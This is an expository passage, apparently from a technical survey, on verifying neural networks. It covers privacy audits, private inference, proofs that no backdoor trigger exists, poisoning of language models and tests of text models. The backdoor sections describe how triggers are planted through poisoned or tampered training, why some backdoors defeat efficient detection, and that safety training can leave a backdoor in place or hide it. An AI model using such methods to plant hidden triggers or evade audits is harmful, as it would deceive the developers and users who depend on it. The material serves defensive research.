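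*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticizes DP-SGD for protecting against an attacker who has the weights, when the users of most commercial models see only the answers. A company that keeps its weights private may be using more protection than it needs. The objection does not apply to VaultGemma, because its weights are public.

### Is a sequence the right unit?

Google ran the 50-token memorisation test on VaultGemma with about a million samples from the training data. It found no exact matches and no approximate matches, which could differ by up to 10%. The same test detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

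The guarantee, however, covers one sequence at a time. According to the technical report, repeated sequences count as separate units, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If a text appears in k sequences, its total ε can reach 2k. Five copies allow an ε of 10, so the text can make a result about 22,000 times more likely. A limit that high provides practically no protection. Long documents have a similar problem because the training data splits them into several sequences, about five for a medical history of 5,000 tokens.

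Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weakness directly in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They took 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and whose beginnings are always followed by the same continuation in that collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model with similar training data. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. One of the passages VaultGemma completed was a long string of random-looking characters, which it was very unlikely to have produced by chance.

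These results are consistent with Google's. A random sample consists mostly of texts that appear only once, which language models rarely memorise, while Diwan and colleagues chose frequent ones. Private training reduced memorisation of these passages by about 30%, even though the guarantee hardly covers them.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two of the answers contained details of real people, which they confirmed on the web. They could not tell whether the model had memorised these details, because they had no access to the training data. A model can produce a correct email address without having memorised it if an employer builds all its addresses from staff names.

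Google's main reply is that the model is meant to work this way. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally state facts that appear in many. A language model that could not learn widely repeated facts would be useless, and most such facts are not private. But frequency is a poor test of whether a fact is private, because a home address can appear on hundreds of websites after a data breach without the resident's consent.

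A developer can also choose a larger unit. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together whenever it is clear which records belong to whom, as with messages on a company's own platform. On the open web, nobody can reliably identify everything written by or about one person. A larger unit also requires more noise or far more data. If the ε values for each sequence are simply added, keeping ε at 2 for someone whose data appears in 100 sequences requires an ε of 0.02 per sequence. Removing repeated texts before training is easier, but it leaves paraphrases of the same private fact.

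### Audits

A guarantee is worth little if the software that is supposed to provide it contains a mistake. Membership inference can reveal such mistakes because differential privacy limits how well it can work. For any attack,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

If an attack on VaultGemma wrongly identifies 1% of the sequences outside the training data as members, it can correctly identify at most 7.4% of those inside. An auditor can also use the formula to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. If an attack finds 30% of the members with a false-positive rate of 1%, the true ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a claim of ε = 2 must be wrong.

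An audit can therefore disprove a guarantee but not prove one, and the number of trials limits what it can disprove. Suppose an auditor runs a procedure 500 times with a record and 500 times without it, and the attack is right every time. With 95% confidence for each rate, the false-positive rate is below about 0.6% and the true-positive rate is above about 99.4%, which shows only that ε is at least about 5. The audit would not contradict a developer's claim that ε = 8, even though the procedure may offer no protection at all.

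*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes an audit that caught an error in a published variant of DP-SGD, which divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards. With C = 1, a batch of 1,000 and an unusual example whose gradient has length 1,000, the correct method clips the gradient to length 1 and then divides, so the example moves the average by 0.001. The faulty variant divides first, which reduces the gradient to length 1, and clipping then leaves it unchanged. This gives the example 1,000 times as much influence, but the noise is the same. The new audit showed that the variant was much less private than claimed in every setting, while an earlier method detected the problem only where the claimed ε was small.

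These audits can detect an error but not locate it. Cebere and colleagues developed a tool that checks the program's internal steps. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on the same dataset with one record changed and forces those steps to give the same outputs as before. If the result of a later calculation that should depend only on the noisy outputs still differs, that calculation must be using the private data directly. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step in the two runs. If they differ by more than the program assumed when it set the noise level, the program adds too little noise.

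For example, suppose a program divides all salaries by the highest one before it adds noise. Removing the best-paid employee changes everyone else's scaled salary, so one person can affect the total far more than the noise allows for. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries, including the widely used Opacus, and found 13 violations of their stated guarantees. According to *JAX-Privacy*, such mistakes are easy to make because clipping, sampling, noise and accounting must fit together exactly, but most training software treats them as separate parts.

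### Secrets in the input

Other privacy properties concern only the finished function and the information that its users enter. Wurm defines two. The first, non-interference, requires that the output not depend on the secret part of the input. This is dependency fairness with a secret in place of the sensitive attribute. In the loan network, suppose income is public and debt is secret. An applicant with income 3 scores 2 with a debt of 1 but 0 with a debt of 3, so the network violates non-interference.

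Wurm considers the exact condition unsuitable for trained models. If a secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will almost certainly make some use of it, though often too little to matter. He therefore proposes a looser condition, output indistinguishability. Given two sets of inputs, every input in each set must have a counterpart in the other whose output differs by at most a tolerance d. This condition compares which outputs are possible, not how common they are. If the scores of two groups both cover the range from 0 to 3.5, the groups satisfy it even if most members of one score near 0 and most members of the other near 3.5. An observer could then still make a good guess at a person's group from their score.

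The second property, inversion resistance, means that an output does not reveal the input. It is measured by the greatest distance between any two inputs that could have produced the same output. A large distance means that the output reveals little. In the loan network, applicants with a score of 0 can have no debt or a debt of 4, so the greatest ℓ∞ distance is 4. Applicants with a score of 2 can have incomes from 2 to 4 and debts from 0 to 1.5, which gives a distance of 2. Only an applicant with an income of 4 and no debt can score 3.5, so this score reveals the applicant's income and debt exactly. A robustness verifier can check the property on two copies of a network.

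Wurm warns that inversion resistance does not replace differential privacy. Inversion resistance is defined over all possible inputs, but real inputs may be much less varied. If nearly every real applicant with a score of 0 owes about 3, the score reveals their debt fairly well. Inversion resistance also does not protect training records, because a network can have many possible inputs for every output and still reproduce a memorised text when someone enters the right prompt.

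### Private inference

Training a model with differential privacy protects the training data but not the prompts people later type into the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8. At all three settings, an attack correctly identified all 1,500 new prompts from the activations in one of the model's middle layers.

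Private inference is meant to protect the user's query from whoever runs the model. One approach relies on special hardware, and OpenAI began testing such a service with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model processes prompts inside isolated hardware that OpenAI cannot look into, and that outsiders can check the hardware's security. Customers still have to trust the hardware and those checks.

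The other approach is to compute on encrypted data, so that the operator never has a readable query. Some forms of encryption allow a computer to add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. This is enough for the weights and constants of a network but not for ReLU, which has to determine whether a number is positive. Manino describes networks that replace ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example,

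0.5 · x² + 0.5 · x + 0.0625

is never more than 0.0625 away from ReLU(x). At x = 3, however, the polynomial gives about 6.06 instead of 3, and at x = −3 it gives about 3.06 instead of 0. An error of this size in one layer can push the inputs of the next layer even further out of range.

Manino treats this as an equivalence problem, in which the encrypted version has to stay close to the original network. A proof therefore has to show that every polynomial's inputs stay within the range where the polynomial is accurate. The operator cannot check this while the service runs, because all the numbers are encrypted.

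## Absence of backdoors: proving that no trigger exists

Someone who can add examples to a model's training data, or alter its finished weights, may be able to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model do what the attacker wants whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses as a senior manager. Without the trigger the system works normally, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the backdoor. The best-known way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data.

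### Trigger, target and success rate

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, define backdoors for image classifiers. The trigger S is a small patch of pixels that replaces part of an image at a position p. The target t is the class that the attacker wants. The success rate is the share of images that the classifier assigns to t once the patch is in place. Let x[S, p] be the image x with the patch S at position p. A classifier f has no backdoor with target t and success rate θ if

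for every patch S of a given size and every position p: Pr(f(x[S, p]) = t) < θ,

where x is a random image. A counterexample is a patch and a position that together reach θ.

An attack on local robustness can change each image differently, but a trigger has to be the same for all of them. A classifier can therefore have an adversarial example close to every image and still have no trigger. A robustness proof does not rule out a trigger either, because a trigger can change pixels by far more than the one to eight brightness levels that such proofs usually cover. For example, a white patch on a dark background changes its pixels by up to 255 levels.

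In the loan network, a patch can fix one input at a chosen value. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4, fixing debt at 0 gets the 75% with an income of at least 1 approved. The best patch on income fixes it at 4, which gets 62.5% of applicants approved if their debts are spread evenly. Both rates are below 90%, so the network has no single-input backdoor at θ = 0.9.

These rates include applicants whom the bank would have approved anyway. Among those it would have refused, fixing debt at 0 gets 66% approved. Pham and Sun likewise exclude images that the classifier already assigns to the target.

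The same network has a perfect trigger for refusals, since the bank refuses everyone with a debt of 3 or more. Nobody planted this rule, and it is sensible lending, but it still counts as a trigger because the definition depends only on what the network does. The permitted patches must therefore exclude changes that ought to decide the outcome. For example, a large enough patch on a picture of a digit could show a different digit.

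### Sampling and solving for digit classifiers

Pham and Sun checked classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels fits in such an image at 676 positions and can have about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations of pixel values at each, too many to try.

Their method uses the fact that if a trigger works on a share θ of all images, it works on all of K randomly drawn images with probability θ^K. If a trigger with a success rate of 90% exists, then at least 0.9^5, or 59%, of random sets of five images have a patch that works on all five. A tester can therefore rule the trigger out by showing that more than 41% of sets have no such patch.

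Each round of the test has three steps:

1. The tool draws K images at random.
2. For each position, a verifier tries to prove that no patch there sends all K images to the target.
3. A statistical test decides whether the results so far are sufficient or another round is necessary.

The loan network shows how the second step works. Let s be the unknown debt that a patch would impose. An applicant with income 2 is approved if s is at most 1, and one with income 3 if s is at most 2, so s = 1 works for both. An applicant with an income below 1, such as 0.5, is never approved, so any set that includes one has no common patch. Five random applicants all have incomes of at least 1 with probability 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The other 76% of sets have no common patch, which is well above the required 41%.

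For a digit classifier, the unknowns are the nine pixels of the patch, while the other 775 pixels keep their values. For each image, linear bound propagation gives a set of inequalities that the nine values must satisfy for the target class to get the highest score. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the inequalities of all K images at once. If no such values exist at any of the 676 positions, the set is safe. One image is often enough to rule out a position, because the target's highest possible score there is below another class's lowest possible score.

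A solution may be a false alarm because the bounds are loose. The tool therefore runs the network on the patched images and, if the patch fails, searches for a better one by optimisation. It reports a backdoor only if the patch also reaches θ on the whole test set. The solver allows fractional brightness values, which makes the proofs slightly stronger than necessary. However, Wurm shows that searches of this kind can find triggers that no image with whole-number pixel values could contain.

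The third step uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of rounds. With θ = 0.9, K = 5 and a margin of one percentage point, the test compares the hypothesis that the verifier can prove about 42% of sets safe with the hypothesis that it can prove only about 40%. It stops when the results are 99 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The chance of wrongly declaring a network free of backdoors is then about 1%.

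Pham and Sun give the example of a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. For target 0, the test ended after 95 rounds, the minimum for these settings, so the verifier must have succeeded in every round. The test needed 98 rounds for target 8, 100 for target 3, 117 for target 5 and 188 for target 2, where the formula implies that 55 rounds ended without a proof.

Ninety-five proofs in a row are far more evidence than a 1% error limit requires. If at most 41% of sets were safe, the chance of even six proofs in six rounds would be only 0.5%. The test takes so long because it is designed to distinguish a safe share of 42% from one of 40%, although the true share here was close to 100%.

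### Results on 51 networks

Pham and Sun's largest experiment used 51 networks with ten possible targets each, giving 510 tasks. In each task, the verifier tried to show that no patch works on all of the first 100 test images, excluding those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target. It succeeded in 455 tasks, including all those for the six largest networks, three of which were convolutional. These proofs rule out only nearly perfect triggers, because a trigger that works on 95% of images would almost certainly fail on at least one image in a set of this size.

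The full method took much longer, so they applied it to only six of the smaller networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it proved three of them free of backdoors for all ten targets and another for nine of the ten. Verification took 32 and 47 minutes for the two of these four networks with three hidden layers of ten neurons, and about six and eight hours for the two with five layers of 50 neurons.

Other settings mostly gave fewer proofs. At θ = 0.8, the tester has to show that more than 67% of sets of five are safe, instead of 41%. Larger sets also raise this threshold. Sets of one image are useless because some patch can usually change a single image's class.

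Unexpectedly, a tanh network trained on clean data had triggers for targets 2 and 5 that worked on at least 80% of images. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, which fool a network on most images although nobody planted them. An attacker could use such a trigger just as well as a planted one, but finding one is not evidence that someone tampered with the network.

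They also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the planted patch every time, in 50 seconds on average. This test was easier than a real audit, because they used only images on which they knew the patch worked.

### What such a proof leaves out

The proof covers one size of patch, one kind of replacement and one target at a time. To cover an irregularly shaped trigger, the tester can use a square patch large enough to contain it, but a larger patch has more unknown pixels and looser bounds. A backdoor can also affect only some images. A trigger that makes the model classify every 7 as a 1 but doesn't affect other digits has a success rate of only about 10% over all images, so the tester has to check the images of each digit separately.

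Triggers that depend on the image are harder to rule out. If an attacker blends a pattern into the image with a known strength, the constraints remain linear and the method still applies. A trigger that looks like a reflection in a window can cover the whole image, and a mathematical description of it would require knowing where the reflection falls. If the trigger can differ freely for every image, the problem includes local robustness as a special case.

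The other limit is size, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49,284 positions for a 3-by-3 patch, and bounds on the large networks that classify such photographs are much looser. Wurm also proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness. Before Pham and Sun, the only certificates against backdoors came from randomised smoothing, which had worked for two-pixel triggers on a toy network with two classes.

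### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company secretly tells paying customers how to get approved by making slight changes to their applications, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount.

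Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results, which differ in what information the algorithm is given.

In the black-box result, the tester can run the classifier but cannot look inside it. The backdoor responds to a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The construction works for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

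In the white-box result, the tester also sees the weights and the training data. The result applies to particular training methods for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are set at random and never trained. The attacker follows the training method exactly and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Quantum-resistant encryption relies on similar assumptions. The version for ReLU networks assumes that a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data is hard to find.

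The white-box result implies that any efficient sound verifier must return "unknown" for nearly all networks from the training method it covers, including clean ones. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network, so if it regularly certified clean ones, its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The same limit applies to proofs of robustness, because the backdoor gives every input an adversarial example. Pham and Sun's proofs do not contradict the theorem, since they cover only fixed patches that replace part of an image.

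The theorem does not cover every way of planting a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, and the defender still has to obtain examples that contain the trigger.

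For networks with many trained layers, it is an open question whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive training. The black-box version is closer to practice. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented it for image classifiers and also used it defensively, as a watermark that lets owners prove a model is theirs.

A customer can avoid the problem by checking the training instead of the model. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the customer supply them, because the white-box attack tampers only with them. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. This approach also does not help a customer who hired the company for its expertise and has no program to prescribe.

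### Certified detection

A detector can still offer a guarantee for a limited family of triggers. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first such detector. It takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the classifier assigns the noisy copies to each class. It then averages these frequencies over the images and takes the highest average. In a clean classifier with four classes, most noisy copies keep the class of their original, so every average is close to 25%. In a classifier with a backdoor, each image lies close to its triggered version, and the classifier assigns that version and much of the region around it to the target class. Some noisy copies of every image therefore fall into the target class, which raises that class's average.

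To decide what counts as high, the auditor trains a few classifiers of the same design on a small set of clean images and sets a threshold s from their results. The detector is certain to catch a backdoor if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where Δ is the largest ℓ2 change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and π is the lowest probability that a triggered image keeps the target class under noise. Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.3 and π = 0.95, the detector catches every trigger with Δ below 1.08. Triggers that are faint and reliable, the qualities an attacker wants, are the easiest to catch with certainty.

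Xiang and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. The table shows their results for random patterns with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75 and a success rate above 90%.

| Images | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
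| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

If the detector does not flag the classifier, the classifier has no trigger that meets the condition on the chosen images. This also proves absence, but for a different family of triggers from Pham and Sun's. A white 3-by-3 patch on a black background is an ℓ2 change of 3 when brightness runs from 0 to 1, much larger than the triggers in the table. Undetectable backdoors must also fail the condition, for instance because a little noise invalidates the signature.

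### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another defence, which removes backdoors without having to detect them. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, starting again at zero after the highest number, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u and the sum of the two answers. Each sum on its own looks random, so the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

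An attacker who plants a wrong answer for one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly. The same approach works for a model if the true relation between inputs and outputs has a suitable structure. For a linear relation without a constant term, f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u), so the user can calculate the output at x from the outputs at x + u and u. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to relations that are close to linear or polynomial, and to some yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. They choose the other inputs so that each looks like ordinary data, on which the model is accurate.

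These guarantees require no assumptions about the model's internals, so they hold even for undetectable backdoors. However, they require the true relation to have a known structure, and nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign has such a structure. The method guarantees only that its answers are accurate on average and do not depend on the backdoor, so an answer can still be wrong for a particular input.

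Adding noise to the input is a simpler way to disable a trigger. It works if the user knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

### Guarantees during training

A developer who controls the training can limit the effect of poisoned data. In Levine and Feizi's 2021 method, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and uses the class that gets the most votes. A poisoned example can change only one vote. Suppose 620 of 1,000 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 300 for "speed limit". Each changed vote reduces the lead of 320 by at most two, so 159 poisoned examples cannot change the result. The same reasoning applies to any image, including one that contains a trigger.

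Each classifier sees only a small part of the data, however, which makes it less accurate. Xiang and colleagues also point out that certified defences of this type require the defender to control an untampered training process. These defences therefore do not protect someone who downloads a finished model.

### Poisoned language models

Language models learn from public text, which attackers can add to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tested whether a trigger phrase would make them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These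 results suggest that larger models are not harder to attack, contrary to what researchers had inferred from measuring poisoning as a percentage of the training data.

Existing guarantees are too weak to cover 250 poisoned documents. A defence that has separately trained language models vote on each answer would need the winning answer to lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models. Differential privacy gives no useful guarantee either, because an ε of 2 per document can add up to 500 for 250 documents.

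Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that planted behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training, and that one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoor harder to detect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. With the more effective of their two triggers, the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the finished model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for the one with 1.7 billion and 93% for the one with 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

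Other experiments found less persistence. Souly and colleagues report that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after training on clean human-preference data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poisoning that has no trigger and shifts a model's preferences in general. After instruction training, the smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%, whereas in the experiments on triggers, larger models kept more of the effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that later training has either removed a backdoor or left it in place.

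### Detectors for language models

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has no trigger, so auditors rely on detectors tested on known backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Models with backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then searches these pieces for phrases that sharply change the model's behaviour when placed before ordinary questions. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger.

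*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's weights with those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests two methods that need only the model's answers. One feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms |
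|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | all 50 models in the corrected test | 2 of 6 clean models, 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 5 of 6 models, by at least one method | 2 of 1,185 clean runs with feedback, 0 of 1,200 with repetition |

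The samples of clean models are small, so a test that raised no false alarms on 13 models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%, with 95% confidence. The two false alarms in the second row came from models whose developers had used a different learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The original threshold was based on models from a single training recipe, and an auditor who examines models from many developers will see far more variety.

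Nearly all the backdoors Microsoft's scanner found had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed output. Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the topic or tone of a request, are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic assumption on a model that reacts to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to what triggers it. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

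## Properties of text models: relations between sentences

A backdoor's trigger phrase changes a language model's answer when it should not. Misspellings, synonyms and polite openings, which are common in ordinary users' text, should not change the answer either. To make this a requirement, a developer has to specify which changes to a text are harmless, which is harder than for images.

### From pixels to words

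Robustness for images is defined using changes too small to see. Manino asks what the equivalent would be for text, where even the smallest change adds, removes or replaces a whole character. A small change can also reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor" differ by one word, and a classifier that rates both as negative is wrong about the second.

A network converts text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a verifier can prove that the network assigns the same class to every point in a ball around a sentence's embedding. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) explain in *NLP Verification* that such a proof may be of little use, because usually only a tiny fraction of the points in the ball correspond to real sentences. Smaller balls are easier to verify but contain even fewer sentences. The mismatch between the ball and real sentences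 is known as the embedding gap.

Casadio and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when asked, as several proposed laws would require. People can ask in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", so they take a question and several rephrasings of it, and verify the model on a box that encloses all the embeddings. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more rephrasings that were not used to build them.

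A box can still include sentences that mean something else. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of the new sentence lies inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the new sentence.

### Metamorphic testing

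Metamorphic testing avoids distances altogether. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the outputs relate, without knowing the right answer to either input. For example, if someone removes a condition from a database search, the new search must return at least as many results as the old one. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as

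R_in(x1, …, xn) implies R_out(f(x1), …, f(xn)), with n at least 2.

This makes it a relational property, and monotonicity of the loan score in income is one example. Testers choose some of the inputs freely (the source inputs) and compute the others from them (the follow-up inputs). The source inputs need no labels, so any collection of text can supply them.

If a model gives conflicting answers to two questions that mean the same thing, at least one answer is wrong, but comparing them does not show which. Both answers may be wrong even if they agree.

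### Typos, synonyms and insults

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and tool for writing tests of text models. An invariance test makes a harmless change, such as turning "thanks" into "thakns", and requires the prediction to stay the same. A directional test requires the prediction to move in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. This is monotonicity applied to adding an insult instead of increasing a number. CheckList also includes tests that use simple sentences with known answers.

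The table shows the failure rates, in percent, of three commercial services and two research models on tests of sentiment analysis. In the first four rows, a change in the output counts only if it exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Exchange a neutral word for a different one | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
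| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

When BERT and RoBERTa classified pairs of questions as duplicates or not, replacing words with synonyms changed their answers in about 13% of cases.

All these models are now long out of date, but Microsoft's own team, using CheckList for about five hours, found many previously unknown faults in a service it had already tested extensively. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues stress that this does not show the services are fair.

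### A language for relations

CheckList's tests mostly compare an input with one altered version of it. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nomos, a language for specifying relations between any number k of runs. The user writes a precondition, code that runs the model, and a postcondition. Nomos then generates a program that searches for violations.

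One specification concerns hotel reviews that have separate sections for praise and complaints. If the complaints from a second review are added to those in the first, the model must not rate the longer review as more positive than the original. Other specifications have a much larger k. For software that lands a simulated spacecraft, one property compares ten games from each of two starting positions and requires at least as many successful landings from the easier position.

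Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models of text, images, speech, tabular data and the spacecraft, and ran 5,000 tests for each property and model. They found violations of 24 of the properties. The hotel-review model violated all four of its properties, with 3,288 distinct violations in 20,000 tests. Of the six properties without violations, four held only because the input in question almost never affected the model's answer.

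### Pairs of reviews

A directional test requires someone to know that "You are lame" is negative. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, remove this requirement by comparing two reviews. Let s(x) be the model's score for how positive review x is, and let T add the same neutral text to any review. Pairwise systematicity requires that

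s(x1) > s(x2) implies s(T(x1)) > s(T(x2)).

If the model scores "A masterpiece four years in the making" above "Light, cute and forgettable", it must still do so after the tester adds "Thank you." to the start of both. The tester does not need to know whether either score is right, or how "Thank you." should affect it.

Pairing also produces many more tests. Manino and colleagues used 10,605 film reviews, which give 10,605², or about 112 million, ordered pairs. They tested a version of RoBERTa trained for sentiment analysis with six added texts:

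| Added text | Position | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| "My friends were happy, though." | end | 10.0% |
| "Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing." | end | 9.0% |
| "As always: popcorn and coke make everything better!" | end | 7.8% |
| "Thank you." | start | 6.8% |
| "I watched this movie with my brother." | start | 5.7% |
| "Here is my review:" | start | 4.5% |

Manino and colleagues call this behaviour fairly systematic. If the added text had shuffled the scores at random, about half of the pairs would have changed order. The 112 million tests are also much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because they come from only 10,605 reviews, and one unstable score can cause thousands of violations. The test treats a swap between two almost equal scores the same as a swap between a very positive score and a very negative one. Some violations may not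 be faults. For example, "My friends were happy, though" suggests that the reviewer was not, so it could reasonably lower the score of a lukewarm review more than that of a hostile one.

Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. The least stable review, which begins "This isn't a 'Friday'", produced violations in 26.9% of its pairs, and the model wrongly rated it as positive. But the model also misclassified some reviews with no violations, including one that it rated as positive although the review calls a comedy "wretched". Manino and colleagues therefore recommend testing both consistency and accuracy.

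They also examined the internal layers of a RoBERTa model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "There is an apple" implies "There is a fruit" because "fruit" is the broader term. Using one of the model's last layers, a simple classifier identified the broader of two words with 98.8% accuracy. If the model based its answers on this information, word pairs that scored higher in that layer should also have scored higher in the final output, or consistently lower, depending on the surrounding sentence. This failed in 40.6% of about nine million tests, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A network can therefore contain the right information without using it consistently.

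### Triples of words

Three-way transitivity applies to models that judge pairs. If v(a, b) is true when the model says that a relation holds between a and b, the requirement is

v(x1, x2) and v(x2, x3) imply v(x1, x3).

Manino and colleagues tested a leading model of word relations based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. One part predicts whether two words are synonyms, and another predicts whether one is a broader term for the other. The researchers drew random triples of words and kept those for which the model predicted that the relation held for the first two pairs. The table shows how often it then predicted that the relation did not hold for the third.

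| Language | Synonyms | Broader terms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| German | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 61.0% | 60.6% |
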